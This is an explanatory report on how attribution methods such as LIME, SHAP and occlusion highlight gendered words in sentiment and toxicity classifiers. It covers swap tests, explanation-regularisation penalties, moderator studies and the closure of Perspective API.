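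The closest recent measurement for language models concerns emotions. In *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*, Herbert, Sun and colleagues (2025) swapped the gender in 1,000 descriptions of people in photographs and asked six models to choose from 26 emotions. GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek and TinyLLaMA showed no significant gender difference for any emotion. GPT-4o mini and Mistral each showed a significant difference for one emotion, and LLaMA 3.3 did for two.

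Herbert and colleagues count three of the six models as biased for at least one emotion, yet conclude that most are. They ran 155 tests at the 5 per cent level. If the tests were independent, about eight would be significant by chance, but only four were. The study therefore provides little evidence of gender bias, but it doesn't rule bias out, because it compares total counts. If a model added "happiness" to 50 descriptions when the person was changed to a woman and removed it from 50 others, the totals would stay the same.

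*Same Sentence, Different Construct* examined models' stated reasons as well as their decisions on hate speech, and nobody seems to have published a comparable test for sentiment. All the language models in these two sentiment and emotion studies are well behind the best systems of late 2026.

### LIME and SHAP on gender-varied sentences

In *Beyond the Binary*, Gupta, Vijay and Ramesh came closest to testing highlights directly. They adapted the Equity Evaluation Corpus so that each sentence had a masculine, a feminine and a neutral version, for example with "my father", "my mother" and "my parent". This gave 280 sentences for each combination of gender and emotion. They then used LIME and SHAP to explain the predictions of XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model related to BERT and trained on social media posts.

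In LIME's explanations, gender-neutral words supported the correct label in 198 of 280 fearful sentences but only 87 of 280 joyful ones, which suggests that these words made sentences look less favourable. Masculine and feminine words showed much weaker patterns.

Among the feminine words, "mother" had the strongest SHAP scores, averaging −0.52 for anger, −0.57 for fear, −0.56 for sadness and +0.54 for joy. Positive scores support the correct label, so "mother" seems to have made sentences of all four emotions look more favourable. "Sister" came next, with scores between −0.30 and −0.39 for the three negative emotions. "Father" had the opposite signs from "mother" and smaller scores, between 0.10 and 0.21 in size.

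The only check on these highlights was whether LIME and SHAP agreed on the direction of each word's effect. They agreed for 44 to 89 per cent of the words, depending on gender and emotion, and for 59 per cent overall. They would agree about half the time by chance. They disagreed on all four emotions for "mother", the most strongly highlighted word in the study, so at least one of them is a poor guide to how the classifier treats that word.

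Gupta and colleagues treat a word as probably biased if LIME and SHAP consistently agree on it. By that rule, "father" is biased and "mother" is not, even though "mother" has much larger SHAP scores. But two methods can agree and both be wrong, especially when both work by removing words from very short sentences.

Because every sentence already existed in three versions, the study could easily have checked the highlights independently by subtracting the classifier's score for the "my father" version from its score for the "my mother" version. It reports no such comparison and leaves other measures of bias to future work. The study therefore shows which words LIME and SHAP highlighted, but not which highlights were right.

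### A review with "actress" and "actor"

A highlight and a swap test measure different things, so a check needs both. Suppose three classifiers each score the review "The actress was wonderful", the same review with "actor" instead, and the review with "actress" removed. The invented scores run from 0 (unfavourable) to 1 (favourable).

| Classifier | "Actress" | "Actor" | Word removed | Occlusion score of "actress" | Change after swap |
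|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 | +0.20 | 0 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0 | +0.10 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | −0.10 | +0.10 |

Classifier A relies on "actress", but it would rely on "actor" just as much, so the highlight is faithful and the swap changes nothing.

Classifier B is biased, yet its explanation does not highlight "actress", just as occlusion barely highlighted "David" in the kitchen sentence. In classifier C, the highlight and the swap test both point to "actress".

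All of these highlights are faithful. A strong score for "actress" would be unfaithful if the classifier had returned 0.90 for all three texts. Occlusion can't produce such a score here, but a gradient method or a noisy SHAP estimate could.

### Comparison with words that people marked

In *Detecting Gender Stereotypical Language using Model-agnostic and Model-specific Explanations*, Jeyaraj and Delany (2025) tested the plausibility of highlights. They trained BERT classifiers to detect gender stereotypes, hate speech and the sentiment of film reviews. Three crowd workers then marked the important words in texts that the classifiers had labelled correctly.

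The table shows the overlap between highlighted words and words that at least two people marked, as a share of all the words in either set.

| Task | LIME | SHAP | Integrated Gradients | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender stereotypes | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Hate speech | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Positive sentiment | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Negative sentiment | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

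The very low figures for sentiment don't mean that most highlights were wrong. People also disagreed with each other, and two of them marked the same word in only 92 of 850 positive reviews, compared with 417 of 420 hateful texts. Long reviews also lower the overlap. If people agree on three words and a method highlights 30, including all three, the overlap is 3/30 = 0.1.

Jeyaraj and Delany report the share of gendered words only for the stereotype task, where such words are often relevant. They found that more than 95 per cent of the influential words were not gendered and that the methods rarely picked out pronouns. However, they ignored the scores given to stop words, the very common words that software often filters out. Most stop-word lists include "he" and "she", which could explain why pronouns were rare. The comparison therefore can't show whether explanations of sentiment classifiers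 highlight "she" too often.

### Errors in averages over many reviews

Companies often use sentiment scores in bulk. Kardkovács and colleagues mention Salesforce, ServiceNow and Atlassian, whose platforms use such scores to track customer satisfaction. Averaging the scores cancels out errors in different directions but not errors in the same direction.

Suppose a classifier adds 0.02 to every customer message with "she", about the size of the typical gap in the 2018 competition. A company compares two equally good support agents, a woman and a man, by the average score of messages about them. The woman's average will tend to be 0.02 higher, however many messages the company collects. If single scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, the random error in the difference between two averages of n messages each is

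0.4 × √(2/n)

With 100 messages per agent, this is 0.057, so chance variation hides the bias of 0.02. With 10,000 it is 0.006, so the false difference looks real. The bias has less effect if the company only counts favourable messages, because adding 0.02 changes the label only of messages just below the cut-off.

By contrast, the RoBERTa base classifier with balanced training data had a total bias of 0.00 points, so its errors would largely cancel in an average over similar reviews. The scores of individual reviews still moved by 0.27 points on average.

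Researchers also use sentiment classifiers to measure gender bias in other models, where a consistent error is a bigger problem. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) used one to score the responses of 22 language models to gender-swapped prompts. If the classifier scored text containing "she" more positively, a language model that wrote identical praise for men and women would look biased. As a check, the study repeated the scoring with VADER, a tool based on a fixed word list, and the two sets of results correlated at 0.785. This supports the overall ranking of the models but doesn't rule out an error that affects all of them equally.

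A wrong highlight doesn't change these averages, because the attribution method only explains the classifier's scores. Wrong highlights matter when an analyst averages the highlights themselves, for instance to list the words that drive customer satisfaction. If SHAP wrongly gave "mother" an attribution of 0.5 in every sentence, the average over 280 sentences would still be 0.5.

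## Training a classifier to ignore identity terms

If a toxicity classifier really does react to "gay" or "woman", developers can use its highlights to repair it. In a method called explanation regularisation, they add a training penalty that grows with the attribution scores of listed identity terms, so the classifier has to learn to predict toxicity from other words.

### The penalty and one training step

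Training normally minimises a task loss, which is large when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. Explanation regularisation minimises

L = task loss + α × Σ φ(w)²

where the sum runs over the listed identity terms in a text, φ(w) is the attribution score of term w, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Because of the square, strong negative scores cost as much as strong positive ones.

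Suppose a very simple classifier has a weight of 2 for "woman", a weight of 1 for "stupid" and a constant of −2. It adds these up to a raw score s and converts it into a probability of toxicity, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A comment with the label "toxic" contains both words. With α = 0.1, one training step goes as follows:

1. The raw score is 2 + 1 − 2 = 1, which gives a probability of 0.73 and a task loss of −ln 0.73 = 0.31.
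2. The software removes "woman" and runs the classifier again. The raw score falls to −1, so the occlusion score of "woman" is 2.
3. The penalty is 0.1 × 2² = 0.4, and the total loss is 0.71.
4. The software calculates how the loss changes with each weight. The task loss has a slope of 0.73 − 1 = −0.27 for both words. The penalty adds 2 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.4 for "woman", so the slope for that word becomes +0.13.
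5. Each weight moves against its slope, here by half the slope's size. "Stupid" rises from 1 to 1.13, and "woman" falls from 2 to 1.93.

Without the penalty, the weight of "woman" would have risen to 2.13 just because the word appeared in a toxic comment. With the penalty, the toxicity is attributed to "stupid" instead. But the penalty has less effect as the attribution score shrinks. If "woman" had a weight of only 0.5, the penalty would add just 0.1 to the slope, and the same comment would increase the weight. A small α therefore reduces the classifier's reaction to a word without eliminating it.

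### From Wikipedia comments to BERT

Liu and Avci (2019) tried an early form of this penalty in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*. They trained a small network on the Wikipedia comments from which Jigsaw's classifier had learned to associate "gay" with toxicity, and penalised the Integrated Gradients scores of identity terms. With ordinary training, the network gave "I am gay" a toxicity score of 0.915 and "I am straight" 0.085. With the penalty, the scores were 0.141 and 0.144.

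They set the penalty's strength to a million, so an attribution of 0.001 added 1 to the loss. For comparison, they trained a network on comments in which the same placeholder replaced every identity term.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Placeholder | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, all comments | 0.728 | 0.607 | 0.752 |
| F1, comments with identity terms | 0.692 | 0.528 | 0.697 |
| Missed toxic comments, as a share of comments with identity terms | 5.7% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
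| False positive equality difference on templates | 2.77 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The placeholder guarantees a perfect result on the templates because it makes sentences about different groups identical. The penalty did almost as well without missing more abuse. But the templates seem to use the same identity terms as the penalty, so they can't show what happens with unlisted terms.

The penalty also changed the network's embeddings. After ordinary training, the nearest neighbours of "gay" were swear words. With the penalty, its nearest neighbour was the padding token, a blank added to short comments to lengthen them.

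Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, wanted BERT to use the context of an identity term rather than ignore the term altogether. They trained a simple word-count classifier on posts from Gab and picked 25 group identifiers from its most heavily weighted words. The list includes "muslim", "black", "gay", "transgender", "woman" and "women", but not "man", "men" or any pronoun. This method targets words that a classifier already associates with hate, but it can leave one word of a pair without a penalty, so a classifier could learn to ignore "women" and still give weight to "men".

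They scored these words with Sampling-and-Occlusion:

φ(w) = average of [s(x) − s(x without w)]

Here, s is the raw score for "hate" minus the raw score for "not hate", and the average is over versions of the text in which a language model has replaced the words around w.

This averaging lets the classifier rely on an identity term in some contexts without a penalty. Suppose removing "women" from "I hate women" lowers the raw score by 1.2, but removing it from three other versions, such as "I met women", raises the score by 0.4 each time. The average is (1.2 − 3 × 0.4)/4 = 0, so there is no penalty. A penalty on plain occlusion would be based only on the 1.2 drop for "I hate women".

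### Fewer false alarms on news articles

Kennedy and colleagues trained BERT on the Gab Hate Corpus, which had 24,353 training posts (2,027 hateful), and on a dataset from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, which had 7,896 training sentences (1,059 hateful). They used only 10 of the identifiers for Stormfront, and at most one of these, "homosexual", marks gender, so those results are weak evidence about gendered words.

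To count false alarms, they collected 12,500 New York Times articles, about 500 for each of the 25 identifiers. They assumed that none of the articles was hateful, except perhaps in quotations, so accuracy on this set is the share of articles that the classifier does not label as hateful.

Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick later reran most of the experiment with the original code (*Reproducibility Report*, 2021). The table shows percentages for the classifiers trained on Gab posts, with the original result first and the rerun second. Recall is the share of hateful posts that the classifier found.

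| Training | Recall | F1 | New York Times accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 66.8 / 57.7 | 67.9 / 60.1 | 77.8 / 70.5 |
| Identifiers deleted | 60.1 / 56.0 | 63.4 / 57.8 | 89.8 / 84.4 |
| Penalty on occlusion, α = 0.1 | 69.7 / 60.3 | 64.1 / 56.5 | 89.4 / 90.2 |
| Penalty on Sampling-and-Occlusion, α = 0.1 | 69.0 / 66.2 | 69.5 / 64.2 | 83.2 / 74.6 |
| Penalty on Sampling-and-Occlusion, α = 1 | 69.4 / – | 66.7 / – | 90.1 / – |

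In the original experiment, ordinary BERT wrongly flagged 22 per cent of the articles. Deleting the identifiers from all texts reduced this to 10 per cent, but the classifier then missed more hate speech. The stronger Sampling-and-Occlusion penalty also reduced it to 10 per cent, without making the classifier miss more hate speech.

The stronger penalty reduced precision on Gab itself, the share of flagged posts that were really hateful, from 69.9 to 64.3 per cent. The model trained with the weaker penalty kept precision at 70.2 per cent but still flagged 17 per cent of the news articles. Its F1 was 1.6 points higher than ordinary BERT's, but ordinary BERT's F1 had a standard deviation of 3.1 points over ten runs. The evidence that the penalties reduce false alarms is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they improve detection of hate.

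Kennedy and colleagues also ranked words by their average importance before and after training with the penalty. The word "muslim" fell by 1,855 places, while "infection" rose by 2,556 and "poisoned" by 357. They conclude that the classifier had learned from the context of identity terms. But "stayed" rose by 5,606 places and "alive" by 1,013, and neither word is an obvious sign of hate. The ranking also uses the attribution scores that the penalty lowered, so the drop for "muslim" is not independent evidence that the classifier relies on the word less.

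### What the rerun found

Purohit and colleagues got lower scores than the original study almost throughout, but the pattern on Gab was similar. The weaker penalty raised accuracy on the news articles by 4 points over ordinary BERT, compared with 5 in the original. Recall was 10 points higher with the weaker penalty than with the identifiers deleted.

In the original experiment on Stormfront, the stronger penalty raised news accuracy from 92.3 to 95.4 per cent. The rerun did not reproduce this improvement; accuracy was 90.9 per cent with the penalty and 91.9 per cent without it.

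Purohit and colleagues count the Stormfront claim as reproduced and the claim about higher recall on Gab as not reproduced, but their tables show roughly the opposite. They had older hardware and did not have time to repeat the Sampling-and-Occlusion version as often as they wanted, so small differences between the two studies mean little.

They also tried a new dataset with 6,555 training tweets, where the Sampling-and-Occlusion penalty raised F1 from 51.6 to 66.4 per cent, far more than any gain in the original study. This result needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it. They report no separate test of false alarms on identity terms for these classifiers.

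### Choosing the strength of the penalty

Wang and colleagues tested the penalty with several attribution methods on BERT and RoBERTa, training separate classifiers for race, gender and religion. They left out SHAP because training requires calculating how each attribution score changes with the classifier's weights, which is difficult for SHAP.

If α is too small, the bias remains, and if it is too large, the classifier may lose accuracy. Wang and colleagues tried five values, from 0.01 to 100 for most methods, and kept the one with the best balance on validation comments:

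balance = 2 × accuracy × fairness / (accuracy + fairness)

Fairness here is 100 minus a measure of bias. For ordinary BERT, with an accuracy of 78.97 per cent and an individual unfairness of 3.64 points for race, the balance is

2 × 78.97 × 96.36 / (78.97 + 96.36) = 86.8

Around these values, a point of accuracy counts about one and a half times as much as a point of fairness. A penalty that raises fairness slightly but lowers accuracy by the same amount therefore makes the formula's score worse.

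They made this choice separately for each measure of bias. The classifier with a smaller gap in missed abuse may therefore not be the one with lower individual unfairness, so a developer who can deploy only one may not get both improvements.

### Which kinds of bias the penalty reduced

The penalty most consistently reduced the gap between groups in how often the classifier missed abuse. It also shrank the accuracy gap considerably for gender and lowered individual unfairness for race. In the gender experiments, most methods reduced accuracy little or not at all, and a penalty on plain gradients raised it slightly.

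For ordinary BERT, the gap in false positives between comments about women and comments about men was only 0.03 points, so the penalty had little room to reduce it. This experiment therefore can't show whether the penalty would help a classifier that flags harmless comments about women as toxic.

Wang and colleagues give exact figures for one penalty on Integrated Gradients scores, applied to race. Each row describes the classifier with the best balance for that measure. All figures except the balance are percentages or percentage points.

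| Measure of bias | Bias before | Bias after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Balance before | Balance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in missed abuse | 8.85 | 2.14 | 78.97 | 77.98 | 84.6 | 86.8 |
| Individual unfairness | 3.64 | 2.98 | 78.97 | 78.37 | 86.8 | 86.7 |
| Gap in false positives | 1.04 | 3.34 | 78.97 | 78.55 | 87.8 | 86.7 |
| Gap in accuracy | 1.63 | 3.34 | 78.97 | 78.55 | 87.6 | 86.7 |

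The gap in missed abuse shrank by three-quarters, while accuracy fell by one point. Individual unfairness also fell, but by so little that the balance was slightly worse than before. The other two gaps grew. The two identical values of 3.34 may be a copying error, but another version of the penalty also gave two similar values, 3.67 and 3.42.

Balancing the data can reduce individual unfairness more than a penalty does. A penalty on input times gradient lowered it to 1.47 points for race and 0.55 for gender. Adding copies of the training comments with the groups swapped, without any penalty, lowered it to 0.55 and 0.49. But the swapped copies also widened the racial gap in missed abuse from 10 to 18 points, whereas the penalties narrowed it.

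Combining the penalty with swapped copies reduced individual unfairness to 0.001 points for both race and gender. Wang and colleagues don't report these classifiers' accuracy, which matters because a classifier that gave every comment the same score would have an individual unfairness of zero.

The list of terms can be short. Penalizing only "he", "his", "him", "she" and "her" worked almost as well for gender as penalizing the full list of 222 words per gender, and it preserved accuracy better.

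### If the highlight was wrong in the first place

The penalty is meant for a classifier that relies on the highlighted word. If the highlight comes only from the attribution method, there is no such reliance to remove. In the earlier example, masking "She" in "She is late" raises the score by 0.2 because the classifier reacts to the missing subject. The penalty would be α × 0.2², and training could reduce it by making the classifier less sensitive to missing words. The classifier would still treat "she" and "he" alike, as it did before training.

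Penalising a suppressor can even create a bias. In the earlier example, a crude abuse detector x₁ counted gendered words by mistake, and the classifier subtracted their number x₂ to correct it. A strong penalty on x₂ would remove the correction. If half the texts are toxic and half contain one gendered word, the best linear classifier that remains is

f = 0.5x₁

A harmless text would now score 0 without "woman" and 0.5 with it, although the original classifier treated both texts the same.

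Kennedy and colleagues' penalty would avoid this mistake because it scores "woman" by removing the whole word, which gives a score of zero from the start. More generally, developers can run a swap test before adding a penalty, then judge the penalty's effect by the classifier's predictions rather than its new highlights. They can check those predictions on news articles and templates, and by measuring individual unfairness. If the highlight was wrong, removing it should not improve any of these results.

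### If gender matters to the label

A classifier that ignores "women" can't tell "I hate women" from "I hate Mondays". Liu and Avci acknowledge that their penalty makes the classifier disregard identity terms even when someone uses them as insults. Kennedy and colleagues make the same point about deleting identity terms, and the drop in recall on Gab supports this.

Recent language models have made this kind of mistake, although none is known to have been trained with such a penalty. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* found that Hy4 missed hate against women in 30 templates. In 22 of them, the model's stated reason was that the sentence was personal or did not target a group. For the same sentence about another group, the model named the group as protected. DeepSeek classified a threat to murder "that woman" as violence against an individual, but flagged the same threat against each of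 the other six groups as hate speech. A penalty that pushes the score of "woman" towards zero in every context could encourage the same mistake.

A penalty need not make the classifier ignore an identity term completely. Sampling-and-Occlusion penalises only the term's average effect. Overall recall on Gab did not fall, but Kennedy and colleagues don't break their results down by identifier, so the classifier could still be missing more abuse of women.

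Wang and colleagues' smaller gaps in missed abuse are encouraging, but a gap can shrink even when the classifier misses more abuse of both genders. If a classifier misses 30 per cent of the abuse of one gender and 42 per cent of the abuse of the other, the gap is 12 points. If it misses 45 and 47 per cent after training with the penalty, the gap is only 2 points, but more abuse of both goes undetected. Anyone who uses the penalty should check the false negative rate for each group as well as the gap. In misogyny detection, where the label itself depends on gender, a penalty on every use of "women" is hard to justify.

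### If the scores fall but the bias stays

Dimanov and colleagues warned that training can give a sensitive feature a low attribution score while the model remains biased. A classifier that no longer reacts to "she" may still react to other words, such as "kitchen". The gradient of a probability also shrinks as the classifier becomes more certain, so training can lower a gradient penalty even if "woman" still changes the raw score as much as before.

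Wang and colleagues tested whether explanations still revealed bias after such training. They measured again how well attribution scores tracked individual unfairness, this time in BERT classifiers they had trained with penalties for race. Occlusion and most scores based on the L2 norm worked about as well as before, and some worked better. Integrated Gradients was the exception among the L2 scores and tracked unfairness less well when the penalty had also used gradients. Attention became much less reliable, especially when the penalty had acted on attention itself.

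A developer should therefore not check a classifier with the same attribution method that the penalty used. Occlusion is a better choice, and a swap test avoids the problem because it doesn't use attribution scores.

Despite this result, a person looking at the highlights might still miss the bias, because a correlation stays the same even if every score shrinks to a tenth of its size. A program that ranks comments by their score for "Black" could still find the most biased predictions, while a moderator might see only pale colours on those comments. Wang and colleagues also chose the strength of the penalty to make the classifiers fairer, so their experiment doesn't cover a developer who tunes it to make a biased classifier look unbiased.

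## Acting on highlights in content moderation

A wrong highlight matters when someone acts on it. A developer may change the classifier, an author may rewrite a post, and a moderator may uphold or reverse a flag. Researchers have studied how people use highlights and other explanations, but nobody seems to have run an experiment with wrongly highlighted gendered words. Most claims about the harm from such highlights are therefore inferred from related studies.

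If an explanation wrongly highlights "woman" and a developer deletes the word from all texts or penalises the classifier for relying on it, the real cause of the false alarms remains. In Kennedy and colleagues' experiment, deleting identity terms made BERT miss more hate speech. Penalising a suppressor could also create a new bias, though so far only a calculation supports this.

Some tools also show people writing posts which words were flagged as toxic. *DeMod* (2024) checks a post before publication, displays the keywords behind a toxic result and suggests a rewrite. A user who sees "woman" highlighted may remove the word or conclude that the platform objects to the topic. If the highlight is wrong, the classifier will probably flag the edited post again. People who write about women or gay people might then post less, though this is an inference.

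There is better evidence that highlights are a poor guide to editing. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2022), participants edited texts to lower a classifier's confidence after a training phase in which some saw highlights. With a BERT classifier, popular kinds of highlights did not help them lower its confidence further, but word weights from a simple linear model that imitated BERT did.

When an explanation wrongly highlights the word "woman", a moderator might take the highlight as evidence and uphold the flag, or might reverse the flag because the word looks so innocent.

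### Experiments with highlighted words

*Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity* (Carton, Mei and Resnick, 2020) describes an experiment with 480 crowd workers. Each saw 48 comments from Wikipedia talk pages and guessed what share of an earlier group had called each comment toxic, choosing from under a quarter, a quarter to a half, a half to three-quarters, or more. The researchers deliberately included many comments that their classifier got wrong. They argue that explanations are useful only if they help people overrule a model's mistakes more often than its correct predictions.

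The classifier consisted of two networks, one that selected words from the comment and one that predicted toxicity from those words alone. The selected words became the "full" highlights. "Partial" highlights kept only the most important passage, while "keyword" highlights marked words that a separate, much simpler classifier associated with toxicity. Each condition had 80 participants.

| What participants saw | Correct | Rated too low | Rated too high | Seconds per comment |
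|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 54.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.2 |
| Full highlights | 51.4% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.8 |
| Prediction | 52.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.9 |
| Prediction and full highlights | 52.4% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 10.0 |
| Prediction and partial highlights | 52.6% | 35.7% | 11.6% | 10.7 |
| Prediction and keyword highlights | 51.8% | 34.6% | 13.5% | 9.9 |

The paper calls the two kinds of error false negatives and false positives. These and the correct answers add up to 100 per cent, so the errors must be comments that participants placed in too low or too high a category.

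Highlights did not improve participants' accuracy. Seeing the prediction made participants agree with the classifier more often, whether it was right or wrong, and highlights did not change this significantly. However, the highlights removed the extra time participants needed to consider a prediction.

Highlights without a prediction made participants more lenient. They overestimated the toxicity of fewer comments and underestimated it in more, and both changes were statistically significant. Carton and colleagues think people concentrated on the coloured words and overlooked toxicity in the rest of the text. Comments that the classifier labelled harmless had little or no colour, and participants were less inclined to question this absence than a highlight.

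The experiment therefore doesn't support the fear that highlights generally make people too severe. A moderator may well dismiss a highlight on "she" but miss an unhighlighted insult later in the comment. Carton and colleagues don't report results for particular words, so this is a guess.

Because the keyword highlights came from a different classifier, they did not necessarily explain the prediction next to them. Participants still did about as well with them as with the full highlights, so faithfulness gave them no measurable advantage.

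The participants were untrained, and the classifier matched the experiment's labels on only 37.5 per cent of the comments. Professional moderators might use highlights differently. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) tested 25 moderators from Snapchat. Each judged 800 posts without an explanation, 800 with the policy rule that the post had supposedly broken, and 800 with highlighted passages.

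Every highlight had a label stating its role. In a post that compared immigrants to parasites, for example, "immigrants" would be labelled as the target and the protected characteristic, and the comparison as dehumanising. The moderator can then see that the identity term refers to whom the post is about, whereas a plain colour could suggest that the term itself is abusive.

The labelled highlights saved an average of 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4 per cent, while the policy text made no difference. With the labelled highlights, 36 per cent of the moderators became significantly faster, 12 per cent became slower, and the rest showed no significant change. In a survey afterwards, 84 per cent preferred the labelled highlights.

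Accuracy did not change significantly, even for harmless posts or for hateful posts with a wrong explanation. This is the most reassuring result for moderators, but the conditions were favourable because people had written the explanations and only 10 per cent of the posts were hateful posts with a deliberately wrong one. Calabrese and colleagues avoided machine-generated explanations because the best available system had an F1 score of only 53 per cent. The study tested wrong explanations of hate speech in general and reported no separate result for gendered words.

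### The closing of Perspective API

Perspective API, the toxicity service in which Jigsaw found and partly repaired the bias against "gay", will shut down on 31 December 2026. One reason given in Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* is that demand for a standalone tool has fallen as AI has advanced. The announcement offers no direct help with moving to another service.

Many researchers depended on Perspective. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that used or studied it. These included 50 that used it to measure online discussion, 29 to filter training data for language models and 61 to evaluate such models.

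Jigsaw retrained its toxicity model without giving users a fixed version to return to. When researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49 per cent. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) found that rescoring also changed the ranking of language models by toxicity. If someone checked a highlight by scoring "she" in January and "he" in June, an update could therefore look like gender bias.

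The other problem is that nobody outside Jigsaw could establish why Perspective was biased. Outsiders could measure how disproportionately often the service flagged LGBTQIA+ content and African-American English, but they lacked details of the raters, their instructions and the texts they saw.

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. The archive preserves a baseline for comparing future classifiers. But a swap test needs scores for both the original and the altered sentence, so once Perspective closes, outsiders can run one only on pairs already in the archive. The review recommends that Jigsaw release its model versions and annotation guidelines. It also recommends that new work use human labels or open models with fixed versions, and fully disclose the prompt when a language model does the judging.

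General language models are already taking over content moderation, and they still raise false alarms. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) counted a news comment as harmless if fewer than half of its raters had called it toxic. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12 per cent of harmless comments without the word "you", but 51 per cent of those that used it four or more times. A single human rater flagged 6 and 10 per cent, respectively.

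Some of the difference could come from harsher language in comments that address someone directly, so Yue and Vance also changed only the pronouns. Haiku flagged the sentence "I recommend you also read this awesome article", but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". In a sample of about 60,000 comments, changing the pronouns removed two-thirds of a false trend in which replies deeper in a thread appeared more toxic.

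All seven language models in the study flagged "you" too often. A moderator who saw "you" highlighted would probably take it for noise, but the highlight could accurately reflect what influenced the model. The study shows that an ordinary pronoun can still strongly affect a recent model, though it did not test "she" against "he".

### Reasons in words

A language model can also give a written reason for its decision. That reason doesn't necessarily describe what produced the decision, and Qwen3-4B's account of its own bias was badly wrong. A written reason might still help a moderator notice something in the text.

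In *BiasX*, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023) asked 454 crowd workers to judge 30 posts, of which ten were easy, ten were subtly toxic, and ten were harmless but looked toxic. Some participants saw reasons written by experts, some saw reasons from GPT-3.5, and some saw none. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions. The percentages for participants who saw no reasons are derived from the published gains.

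| Posts | No reason | GPT-3.5's reason | Experts' reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtly toxic | 56.9 | 56.4 | 64.1 |
| Harmless but toxic-looking | 72.4 | 77.7 | 80.1 |
| All 30 | 75.7 | 77.4 | 80.4 |

GPT-3.5's explanations produced an average gain of 2.4 points across the two difficult groups of posts. The abstract reports this as the gain on subtly toxic posts, but the detailed figures imply a slight loss on those posts. The model explained only 60 per cent of the subtly toxic posts correctly. When it described one of them as harmless, 40 per cent of participants judged the post correctly, compared with 55 per cent of those who saw no explanation.

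A fourth set of participants saw only the name of the group that the post supposedly targeted. Much like a highlight on "women", this identifies the people involved but not what is wrong with the post. It did not improve accuracy, and participants took about four seconds longer per post than those without help. Among them, 56 per cent found the task mentally demanding, compared with 41 per cent of participants who saw full reasons.

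One-sided explanations can persuade people even when they are wrong. In *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3 to generate two explanations for each of 100 tweets, one for why it was hateful and one for why it was not. Among 2,400 respondents, the explanations led to wrong judgements on roughly 20 per cent of the tweets. Showing both explanations together reduced this risk.

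A newer experiment found a similar advantage for opposing arguments. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, asked 450 people in Germany to report illegal posts and choose the law that each post broke. One group received a single suggestion with a reason, another received arguments for and against several laws, and a third had no AI help. When the AI was wrong, 46 per cent of the first group and 74 per cent of the second still chose correctly. When it was right, the figures were 87 and 82 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The second group took longer, with a median of 236 seconds per decision instead of 204.

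Another approach is to tell people what an earlier judgement may have missed. In *ComplLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) gave 232 participants chatbot conversations, each with one group of raters' verdict on whether it was toxic. Participants matched the majority verdict of all raters 49.8 per cent of the time. Adding a strong model's prediction did not help (48.2 per cent), but short written cues about evidence the first verdict had overlooked raised accuracy to 60.9 per cent.

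These cues gave the participant additional evidence rather than an explanation of a classifier's decision. A highlight, by contrast, usually points to a word the moderator has already read. Additional evidence may be more useful to a moderator than a faithful account of how the classifier works.

### A check before acting

A developer can test a suspicious highlight in four steps, preferably on several hundred harmless texts instead of one:

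1. Swap the word for its counterpart and rescore the text. Also try a neutral replacement, because the classifier may react to both genders. Record the size and direction of each change.
2. Repeat the explanation with methods that work differently, such as occlusion and Integrated Gradients. If possible, retrain the classifier with several random seeds and repeat both the explanation and the swap.
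3. Compare false positive rates for harmless texts about women and men. Match the texts by length, topic and the number of times they say "you".
4. Decide whether to change the classifier, the explanation method or neither.

Agreement between attribution methods should count for less than the result of the swap test. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from an AI. They followed the advice more often when they could see that the AI's assessments of the photos and of the specifications agreed, although the advice was right 75 per cent of the time either way. The experiment did not involve attribution methods, but a developer could make the same mistake if LIME and SHAP both highlighted "she".

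The following example uses invented numbers. Four classifiers, each with a cut-off of 0.5, flag the harmless comment "She never answers my emails". The swap replaces "She" with "He", and the neutral version uses the name "Sam". The last two columns come from many matched harmless comments.

| Classifier | Highlight on "She" | "She" | "He" | "Sam" | False positives, women | False positives, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
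| A | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 9% | 4% |
| B | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 5% | 5% |
| C | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 9% | 4% |
| D | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 5% | 5% |

The explanation for classifier A highlights the word "She" strongly, and swapping the word has a large effect on the classifier's score. "She" raises the score by about 0.3, and the classifier wrongly flags harmless comments about women more often. The developer should repair the classifier and keep the explanation method.

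Classifier B's explanation highlights "she" strongly, but neither replacement changes the score much. The attribution method has probably produced the highlight, so a penalty on "she" would be a mistake. If the version with "Sam" had scored 0.35, the highlight would be right, and the developer should compare harmless comments that contain gendered words with those that don't.

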